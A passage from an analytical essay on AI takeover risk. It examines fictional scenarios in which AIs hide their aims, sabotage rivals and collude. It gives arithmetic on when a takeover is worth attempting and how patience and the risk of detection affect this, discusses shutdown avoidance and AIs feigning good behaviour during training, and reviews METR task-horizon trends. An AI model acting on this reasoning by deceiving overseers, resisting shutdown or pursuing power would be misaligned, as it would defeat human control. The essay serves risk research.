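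Waiting is only safe for an AI if nobody discovers its plans and no other AI becomes capable of a takeover first. Sable sabotages other developers because a rival AI could be a worse threat than people are. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to the 2027 scenario, gives the leading company two competitors that are only a month behind. An AI in that position can't count on having decades, or even a year, before it faces an equal. But rivals can also cooperate. In the 2027 scenario's race ending, the Chinese AI works out exactly what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it instead of telling anyone.

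Secrecy also becomes easier as people trust the AI more. Sable must at first hide its abilities, its aims and the fact that it exists outside Galvanic. It leaves a famous mathematics problem unsolved to avoid attention. Agent-5's power is public and popular by 2028, so it has only its aims to hide.

The pace of AI progress affects how long a system would have to hide its intentions. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that rapid improvement makes takeover more likely, partly because developers rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and partly because institutions have less time to react. In Bostrom's account, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence could happen at almost any speed. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, defines a fast rise as minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one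 as decades or centuries. A system that became superintelligent in a few days might need to deceive people only for that long, while one that took thirty years would have to deceive auditors for decades, or else start with good intentions and change later.

None of these AIs plans all the way to the end of its scenario, except possibly Bostrom's. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4 and leaves the details for later. It can't have planned the merger with the Chinese AI, because the version of that AI that made the deal didn't exist yet. Sable doesn't consider a pandemic until at least five months in, when it realizes that it can't reach some military laboratories.

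### How far to trust the figures

Writers choose these durations partly to satisfy readers. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they picked an especially slow and understandable version from those they found plausible. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the overnight run to superintelligence, cutting its nine stages to about three. Yudkowsky and Soares thought readers would find this less believable, even though real events sometimes move that fast.

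AI 2027 builds its scenario forward, one period at a time, from judgments about what would happen next, without aiming at a particular ending. Each step should therefore follow sensibly from the one before, but a long series of sensible steps can still lead somewhere unlikely. The dates are also guesses. By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid AI progress had already moved to 2028, though 2027 was still the year he thought most likely. A later start wouldn't necessarily change how long the later stages take.

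Adding detail to a takeover scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. In a 1983 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations was. The second group gave the higher probability, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. Readers of a takeover scenario can make the same mistake with each vivid stage.

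The obvious remedy is to give every stage a probability and multiply, but this can underestimate the chance of success when the stages are dependent. If a takeover has seven dependent stages and each, judged separately, has a 70% chance of success, multiplying gives 0.7⁷, or about 8%.

That calculation assumes that success at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Suppose instead that the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 45% chance. The average chance for a single stage is still 70%. But a strong AI has a 70% chance (0.95⁷) of completing all seven stages, and a weak one has a 0.4% chance (0.45⁷). The overall chance is therefore 35%, more than four times the first answer. It is higher because an AI that passes the first stage is more likely to be strong, which raises its chance of passing the second from 70% to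 79%.

Having several routes raises the chance of success further. If three separate seven-stage routes each have an independent 8% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 23%. If the AI is either strong or weak as above, three routes raise the total to 49%. A few more routes would hardly matter, because with three the strong AI almost always succeeds and the weak one almost always fails. However, a failed first attempt might alert everyone and close the remaining routes. The AI would then have only one try, and its chance of success would return to 35%.

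All of these probabilities are invented. The example shows only that a 70% chance at each stage is compatible with both an 8% chance of takeover and a chance near 50%. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages in one scenario gives, at best, the probability of that scenario, which is lower than the probability of a takeover by some route.

A little evidence suggests that the routes are interchangeable, at least in fiction. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a 40-minute video changed the book's plot. In the video, Sable has no special long-term memory, thinks in ordinary language, runs as many separate copies instead of one mind, and retrains itself directly instead of steering Galvanic's training. The video also drops the tampering with the smaller model, but the takeover still goes ahead. However, a scriptwriter can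 always find another way around an obstacle, while a real AI might find that several of the alternatives fail for the same reason, such as good monitoring of the developer's computers.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the details are speculative and defend only the ending. They compare the situation to a chess game against the program Stockfish, in which a human can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. The comparison holds for an AI that outclasses people as thoroughly as Stockfish does, which is an extreme version of the strong AI in the example, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular AI is that strong. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning,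 evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things, although Axios notes that some AI agents have already acted maliciously on their own.

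## How far into the future must an AI's goals reach?

In the dated scenarios, the AIs wait from four months to about three years for what they want. Waiting makes sense only for an AI that will still care about outcomes when the wait is over. Carlsmith lists this as one of the conditions for a rational takeover attempt and calls it "adequate temporal horizon". The AI's concern for consequences must extend far enough into the future to cover both the takeover and the use of its new power to get what it originally wanted.

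Carlsmith's example is an AI that has to fetch coffee within the next five minutes. If it can't take over the world in that time, attempting a takeover won't help it get the coffee. Even if it could take over in four minutes, it would have only one minute left to use its new power to get the coffee. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the same two effects for AI systems that might manipulate the people they serve. A shorter horizon makes fewer kinds of influence possible and leaves less time for the influence to produce enough benefit to be worthwhile. Some kinds remain possible because they work quickly.

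Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to require a fair amount of patience, but calls the argument that AIs will be that patient "somewhat hazier" than the rest of the classic case for AI risk. The usual argument is that people will want AI systems for tasks like making money over the next year, so the systems will have to care about results a year away. This supports a horizon of about a year, but the classic arguments often make the much stronger assumption that an AI cares about the whole future of the reachable universe. Whether a year is enough depends on how long a takeover takes and how much the AI would gain from it.

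### The arithmetic of waiting

Let the payoff from behaving well be 1, available now. A takeover attempt succeeds with probability p, and success brings a payoff of R after a delay of T. If the AI's half-life is h, a payoff delayed by T keeps a share 2^(−T/h) of its value. Ignoring any cost of failure beyond losing the payoff from good behavior, the attempt is worthwhile if

p·R·2^(−T/h) > 1

which is the same as

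T < h·log₂(pR)

If a takeover has even odds of success and a payoff a thousand times larger than usual, pR is 500. Since 2⁹ is 512, the AI will wait for up to about nine half-lives. In AI 2027's race ending, people lose control four months after the AI's first deliberate step, so a half-life of two weeks would be long enough. But if the AI gets the payoff only when it no longer needs people, after 33 months, the half-life must be about 16 weeks. A wait of thirty years would require a half-life of a little over three years.

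The longest delay an AI would accept grows in proportion to its half-life but only with the logarithm of the payoff, so a payoff a thousand times larger adds only about ten half-lives. But the payoff can be enormous. In one of Carlsmith's examples in *Scheming AIs*, an AI could make 10⁷⁰ paperclips after a takeover, or about a dozen if it just makes what it can during training. If the takeover had an even chance of succeeding, that AI would wait up to 228 half-lives, which is more than seven months even if its half-life were a single day.

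A takeover would add almost nothing for an AI with other goals. An AI that wants to make at least one paperclip could use the world's resources to make spares and check its count, but its first paperclip already gives it nearly everything it wants. If R is 1.01, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 99%. Even if success were guaranteed, the attempt would be worthwhile only if the delay were at most 1.4% of a half-life.

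The formula applies to an AI whose concern for the future fades gradually, so a large enough payoff can make up for a delay. In the coffee example, the AI gives no weight to anything after its deadline. With a strict five-minute limit, it would turn down 10⁷⁰ cups of coffee that arrived in the sixth minute.

Failure could also leave the AI worse off than if it got nothing, for instance if its developers retrained it to work against its old goal. Call this extra cost C, in the same units. If the AI pays it at the time of the attempt, the condition becomes

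(pR − (1 − p)C)·2^(−T/h) > 1

If the AI pays near the start, because someone catches it preparing, the delay shrinks the prize but not the penalty:

p·R·2^(−T/h) − (1 − p)C > 1

The table gives the longest worthwhile delay, in half-lives, when R is 1,000 and C is either zero or 100.

| Chance of success | No extra cost | Cost paid at the attempt | Cost paid at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.0 | 8.8 | 3.3 |
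| 10% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 3.3 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

A late penalty barely affects an AI with even odds of success, but an early one cuts its acceptable delay by almost two-thirds. An AI with a 1% chance of success shouldn't try at all, however patient it is. So the risk of early detection can matter as much as the half-life.

These figures are too reassuring because the formula assumes that the AI gives up its ordinary payoff while it prepares, whereas Agent-4 and Sable keep doing their jobs. If good behavior brings a steady income that the AI keeps collecting until the attempt, the delay reduces the value of the takeover and the value of continuing to behave well by the same factor. That factor cancels out, leaving the condition pR > 1, whatever the half-life. If preparation reduces the AI's income by 1%, the limit for pR = 500 is nearly 16 half-lives instead of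 nine. Impatience therefore gives an AI good reason to avoid sacrifices for a distant takeover, but little reason to turn down one that is nearly ready. The AI must still care about the period after the attempt, when it would enjoy the results.

### How patient are language models?

Researchers have tried to measure models' patience by asking them to choose between money now and more money later, with conflicting results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every language model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower than human ones.

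Both studies use a hyperbolic formula, in which a payoff delayed by *d* days is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its face value. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a k of about 0.013 for people and less than 0.005 for the models. A payoff therefore loses half its value when it is delayed by about 77 days for people and by more than 200 days for the models.

The shape of the discount curve makes more difference than the rate. The inequality above uses exponential discounting, which, with a half-life of 200 days, halves a payoff's value every 200 days. Hyperbolic discounting also reduces the value to a half after 200 days, but then to a third after 400 and a quarter after 600. An AI with pR = 500 would wait just under five years under exponential discounting and about 273 years under hyperbolic discounting. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbola closely matched the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI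 model from 2024, which means the model gave considerable weight to the distant future.

These numbers are weak evidence about what a model would pursue as an agent. A model may have learned how a sensible investor answers such questions without having any goals about what happens in ten years. Models' answers can also be incoherent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years, so that only the first option could pay out in time. The small model they studied most closely still chose the ten-year option about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

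### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The inequality takes the value of power, R, as given. A well-known mathematical result concerns whether power would be valuable to most agents, and how this depends on the discount factor.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) model the world as a finite set of states. The agent's actions move it between states, and each state carries a reward. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest possible discounted total reward. A state's power is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many different sets of rewards. A state from which the agent can reach many others tends to have more power than a dead end.

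If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state. With random rewards, it is as likely to step into a dead end as toward a region with a thousand options. If γ is 1, it cares only about its average reward in the long run, so its choices depend on where it can end up. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, such an agent will head for the larger of two sets of final destinations if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. "Most" here means that if the rewards in any assignment are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

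Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on usually lets it reach many other states. The theorem therefore implies that these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, and most reward functions make it best not to run straight into the ghost, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

An invented example shows how the discount factor, γ, affects whether an agent avoids shutdown. The agent can shut down immediately, or it can take 100 unrewarded steps to reach a region where it can settle permanently in any of three states. The reward in each of the four final states, including shutdown, is a random number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the agent avoids shutdown 75% of the time. That falls to 68% if γ is 0.999, 27% if it is 0.99, and nearly zero if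 it is 0.9. How close γ must be to 1 for the agent to be likely to avoid shutdown depends on how many steps away the extra options are, just as the inequality depends on T/h and not on h alone.

Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for any discount factor γ, but these require symmetries that few environments have. Their more widely applicable results are for γ = 1. They also prove that power, as they define it, changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that clearly gains power at γ = 1 also gains it when γ is slightly below 1. But this doesn't show that the action is optimal at those lower values. They conjecture, but have not proved, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

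The theorem is also weak evidence about the systems that developers train, because it covers only agents that act optimally and can see the whole state of a finite world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents need not be close to optimal, and they extend the result to many other ways of making decisions. Even so, counting shuffled reward functions doesn't show which goals training selects. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has compared this kind of reasoning to arguing that a car won't work because most arrangements of its parts don't work.

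Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help achieve the agent's goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AIs would attempt a takeover has to show that they would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad finds that the theorem doesn't show this.

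This seems right, although the theorem does count against the view that only a humanlike lust for power could make a machine resist shutdown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position in between. In many situations, nobody can tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants, so a general tendency to seek power is little help in predicting what it will do. The tendency is more useful for predicting an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. In the inequality, p and R are then both large, so even a fairly short half-life is enough.

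### Would training produce such goals?

Like the gold-coin model, a model that gets five minutes for each math problem could learn a goal with no time limit. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith adds that a model might measure time in computing steps or words of text. A limit learned in those units could be much longer than an episode once the model acts in the outside world.

The main argument against this is that training never directly rewards concern for what happens after an episode, and penalizes it whenever it reduces performance within the episode. For example, if the math model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges humanity to solve the problem within a century, it gets no reward. But the penalty applies only when the short-term and long-term goals conflict, which may be rare.

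Developers may also want their models to look further ahead. Carlsmith considers training episodes that last a month, which would directly push a model to care about consequences a month away. He suspects that such a model is somewhat more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future, but says he can't really justify this, and a month is still very different from a trillion years. Training a model to maximize a company's profit over a year would take too long if developers had to wait a year for each result, so they could instead reward actions that seem likely to raise profits later. If that worked, they would have deliberately created a goal that extends beyond the episode.

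Even attempts to make models safe can make their goals reach further into the future. Carlsmith notes that a company wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set the bomb off for a decade. Wanting to avoid distant harm requires some concern for the distant future, though it is not the same as wanting power.

An earlier Carlsmith report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), suggests that training on tasks with many sequential steps will probably produce farsighted agents by default. It also notes that shortsighted agents are more likely to give up power once they have used it. An AI that seizes a data center only to finish today's task might do serious damage without achieving an irreversible takeover.

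The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that short-term training could actively select for long-term goals. If an AI has picked up some arbitrary long-term goal and understands that training will change that goal if it performs badly, it has a reason to perform well now so that the goal survives. This is true whether it wants paperclips in a thousand years or a galaxy filled with music. Only a narrow range of short-term goals leads to equally good performance, essentially those that amount to scoring well. Training that selects only for performance could therefore produce either type of goal, and many more long-term goals than short-term ones would lead to good performance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the same strategy, in which a model with a long planning horizon behaves as its trainers want throughout training and pursues its own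 goal afterward.

Christiano made this argument in reply to an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They doubt that AI would have much advantage in long-range strategy, because the distant future is so unpredictable. They also think a long-term goal will reliably emerge from short-term training only if pursuing it correlates with short-term success. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word. If its goal were to maximize its total score over a long text, it could write "blah" repeatedly. The first few would score badly, but after ten or so the next "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

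The example is good evidence that training doesn't automatically create a desire for later reward. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's argument, which requires a model that already has a long-term goal and understands its own training. GPT-3 had little such understanding. Training a model to predict the next word also doesn't keep it entirely focused on that word, because, according to *Scheming AIs*, the training also rewards computations that help predict later words.

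Edelman replied to Christiano that the story is speculative but plausible. He thinks people are probably wrong about which of several equally successful goals training favors, since they have no close analogy to reason from. Christiano agrees that this is a messy empirical question, and that the effect might not appear early in training. Counting goals has the same weakness as counting reward functions in the theorem, because training may not select among successful goals at random. A model might also acquire a workable short-term goal long before it understands enough to protect a long-term one. In 2023, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human model, trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks, would perform well in substantial part to gain power later.

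### Rewards within and beyond the episode

More recent work examines AIs whose final goal is reward itself. Their goals have a natural time limit because each reward belongs to a particular episode. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a takeover that needs at least six months. An AI that cares only about reward in its current episode has no reason to help with that takeover if the episode is shorter than six months. If it could earn more reward by reporting other AIs' takeover plans, it would report them.

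How safe a reward-seeking AI is depends on how long it believes its episode is. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, an AI that expects its reward as soon as it finishes one piece of software will probably not have time for a takeover. If it treats its entire deployment as one long episode, a takeover could be a realistic way to get a high reward. At the other extreme, *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI that chooses each action only for the return on that action. A takeover by such an AI would be close to impossible, since no single action is enough.

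Researchers who compared reward-seekers in 2026 consider those that care about reward beyond the current episode significantly more dangerous than those that don't. An AI that wants reward only in the current episode has to complete a takeover before the episode ends or cooperate with copies that each want something different. It also has little reason to hide its motives in order to stay in use, because it doesn't care about future episodes. An AI that wants reward for every copy of itself can treat those copies as allies. It may avoid detection so that it can act later, and it might be harder to dissuade from a takeover by offering it resources that people can spare.

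For near-future systems, the same researchers tentatively assign 55% to reward-seekers that stay within the episode and 45% to those that look beyond it, assuming the AI is one or the other. The 45% includes 25% for AIs that would deliberately protect their goals during training and 20% for AIs that wouldn't. Models may start out with the broader goal because people usually write about an AI system as one thing, not as millions of separate conversations. Training then penalizes the broader goal if episodes affect one another. For example, a copy earns less reward if it neglects its own part of a shared coding project to help another copy. Most training so far has kept episodes separate, so this pressure has been weak, but the researchers expect it to grow as developers train more copies to work together.

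A goal can extend beyond the episode without extending far into the future. If a company runs a million copies of a model this afternoon, an AI that wants all of them to score well before midnight cares about a million episodes but only a few hours. It might have many allies for a takeover but still be unwilling to wait a week for the takeover to succeed.

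## How long are the tasks that AI agents can complete?

An AI with goals long-term enough to motivate a takeover would still need the ability to carry one out. No benchmark measures that ability directly, so people usually use METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes humans. By November 2026, it had reached about a working week for leading models. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart of these time horizons doesn't measure the likelihood of a takeover, and that its tasks cover only programming and AI research, though some people who worry about AI have cited it as evidence that catastrophe is near.

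### Timing people, then testing agents

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timing them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR finds them mainly through its staff's professional networks and requires them to pass a qualifying task in their field first. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7.

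AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. Its formula for the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is equivalent to

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half. On a logarithmic scale of task length, it traces an S-shaped curve known as a logistic curve.

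For example, h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 roughly describe Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The formula gives it an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a 12-hour task and 33% for a 40-hour task. METR also reports an 80% time horizon from the same curve, which would be about 70 minutes in this example.

METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. This matters for a takeover because an agent that always fails at a necessary step can't get past it by trying again.

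Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, since someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A 40-hour horizon therefore represents less than a week of an experienced employee's work.

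### From two seconds to a working week

METR found in its original paper, published in March 2025, that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds. An exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity at a definite date.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up in recent years therefore came from changing the test. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and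 raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the measured trend between them.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
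| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's January estimates. In March, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The last row is the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

The intervals widen toward the bottom of the table because there were fewer tasks left that the models couldn't do. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 was more than twice the length of any task METR had tested it on. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

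On November 20, 2026, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models do worse on tasks that need judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

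A work week is about 40 hours, but this is a round figure and, judging by METR's earlier intervals, could easily be off by a factor of two. It roughly fits the older results. Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February, and 40 hours is 1.7 doublings above that, so a trend that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached 40 hours in August.

It is also at the high end of what informed people expected. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

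### How far the numbers can move

The horizons depend on many choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR says that the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model did extremely well on a few public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

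Better performance on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve can take longer to drop to 50%. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% time horizon of recent models by up to 35%.

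Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where it has no usable attempts, it relies on an expert's estimate, and 80% of those fall within a factor of four. By January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction for noise lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, although the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

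However, METR's average of human completion times leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes the horizons too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

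The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Even the factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent pace. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short and the measured doubling time would be too long. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

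A model's horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles and advises against treating the results as universal constants of a model. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

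METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so going from three minutes to 30 looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether these steps are equal, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a set of methods that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how hard each task is from which models pass it, and how able each model is from which tasks it passes. They could then compare the time humans take on a task with its estimated difficulty, instead of using that time as the measure of difficulty.

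Over most of the range, each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by about the same amount. But between two and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A curve that allows for this flat stretch predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's assumption of a steady rise, on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

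This doesn't undermine the overall trend, which they say they don't challenge. When they rescaled the models' estimated abilities and plotted them on METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons. So the chart seems to track the models' abilities well, even though its labels in minutes and hours are misleading in places. The flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which the best agents passed long ago.

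Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the pattern of shorter ones, which is a problem for forecasts of AI agents' time horizon (the length of task they can complete). Difficulty might level off again as tasks get longer, or it might rise steeply. If a month-long project needs few skills that a week-long project doesn't, an AI that had mastered week-long projects might need very little improvement to complete month-long ones, and its horizon would jump. If month-long projects need something new, such as learning from mistakes made weeks earlier, ability could keep rising steadily while the horizon barely moved.

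### A working year, and a thousand of them

With those cautions, going from week-long tasks to year-long ones would take about 5.6 doublings, since a working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week, and 2⁵·⁶ is about 50. The table uses both the recent doubling time and the older one.

| Length of task | Hours | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
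| Working month | 167 | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Working year | 2,000 | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 10 person-years | 20,000 | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |
| 1,000 person-years | 2,000,000 | 15.6 | 56 months | 109 months |

If the trends hold from November 2026, the best models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year in July 2028 on the fast trend and in March 2030 on the slow one. For tasks that take 1,000 person-years, the dates would be July 2031 and December 2035. The choice of doubling time changes these dates more than a large error in the starting point would.

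The fast projection assumes that developers can keep up the pace of the last two or three years, but it could be too slow. In November 2026, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also uses a broader index of capabilities, so it doesn't convert directly into time horizons. But if the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a time horizon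 of one working year would be 10 months away.

The slow projection assumes that progress drops back to its average since 2019. One reason to expect this is that much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer immediately. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to use when success is slow to confirm. A developer who must wait months to learn whether an agent's project worked will get far less feedback from each month of training. However, METR had seen no sign of the exponential growth slowing, and the November update reports that it has continued.

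Both projections also assume that the pattern in METR's tasks holds for tasks 50 times longer. Even if it does, AI agents would have a 50% chance of success on well-defined software work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overstate the length of the real-world tasks that AI can do.

A time horizon may not be a meaningful measure for a task of 1,000 person-years. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is 11 doublings from today's horizon. No one could finish a longer task alone, so METR would have nobody to time. It could time a team, but teams divide up large projects, and METR doesn't count work that divides easily as one long task. To do 1,000 person-years of work, an AI might therefore need a horizon of a few months or years, many copies, and a good way of coordinating them. The bottom row of the table is more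 useful as an illustration of how fast exponential growth is than as a forecast.

These figures can't be compared directly with the length of the takeover scenarios, because they measure one person's labor on one task, while the scenarios are described in elapsed time. In AI 2027's race ending, people lose control four months after the AI's first deliberate step. For one person, four months is about 670 working hours, which is four doublings from 40 hours, or 15 months away at the recent pace. But the scenario has 300,000 fast copies working at once, and they could do millions of hours of work in four months. How much of that work would have to form a single long task depends on how well it divides.

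## Do benchmark results carry over to plans that people resist?

Nobody tries to stop an AI agent from finishing a METR task. The agent gets a clear goal, a computer to work on and six separate runs at each task, so one disastrous run does it little harm. METR's original paper names five systematic differences between such tasks and real work: programs score the tasks, no other people or agents take part, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and not much changes unless the agent changes it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark isn't designed well enough to be the bellwether of AI progress it is now used as.

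A takeover that people resist would differ from a benchmark task in at least six ways.

| | Typical benchmark task | Takeover plan |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | None | People who investigate, adapt and fight back |
| Checking success | A program gives a verdict | Often unclear whether a step has worked |
| Feedback | Within minutes or hours | For some steps, only after weeks or months |
| Mistakes | The agent can try again | Some are final, such as getting caught |
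| Knowledge needed | Mostly in the instructions and files | Partly unwritten, such as which officials trust each other |
| Secrecy | Unnecessary | Perhaps essential throughout the preparation |

No experiment combines all six, and one that did would be hard to tell apart from an attempted takeover. But researchers have tested most of them separately.

### Work that a program can't grade

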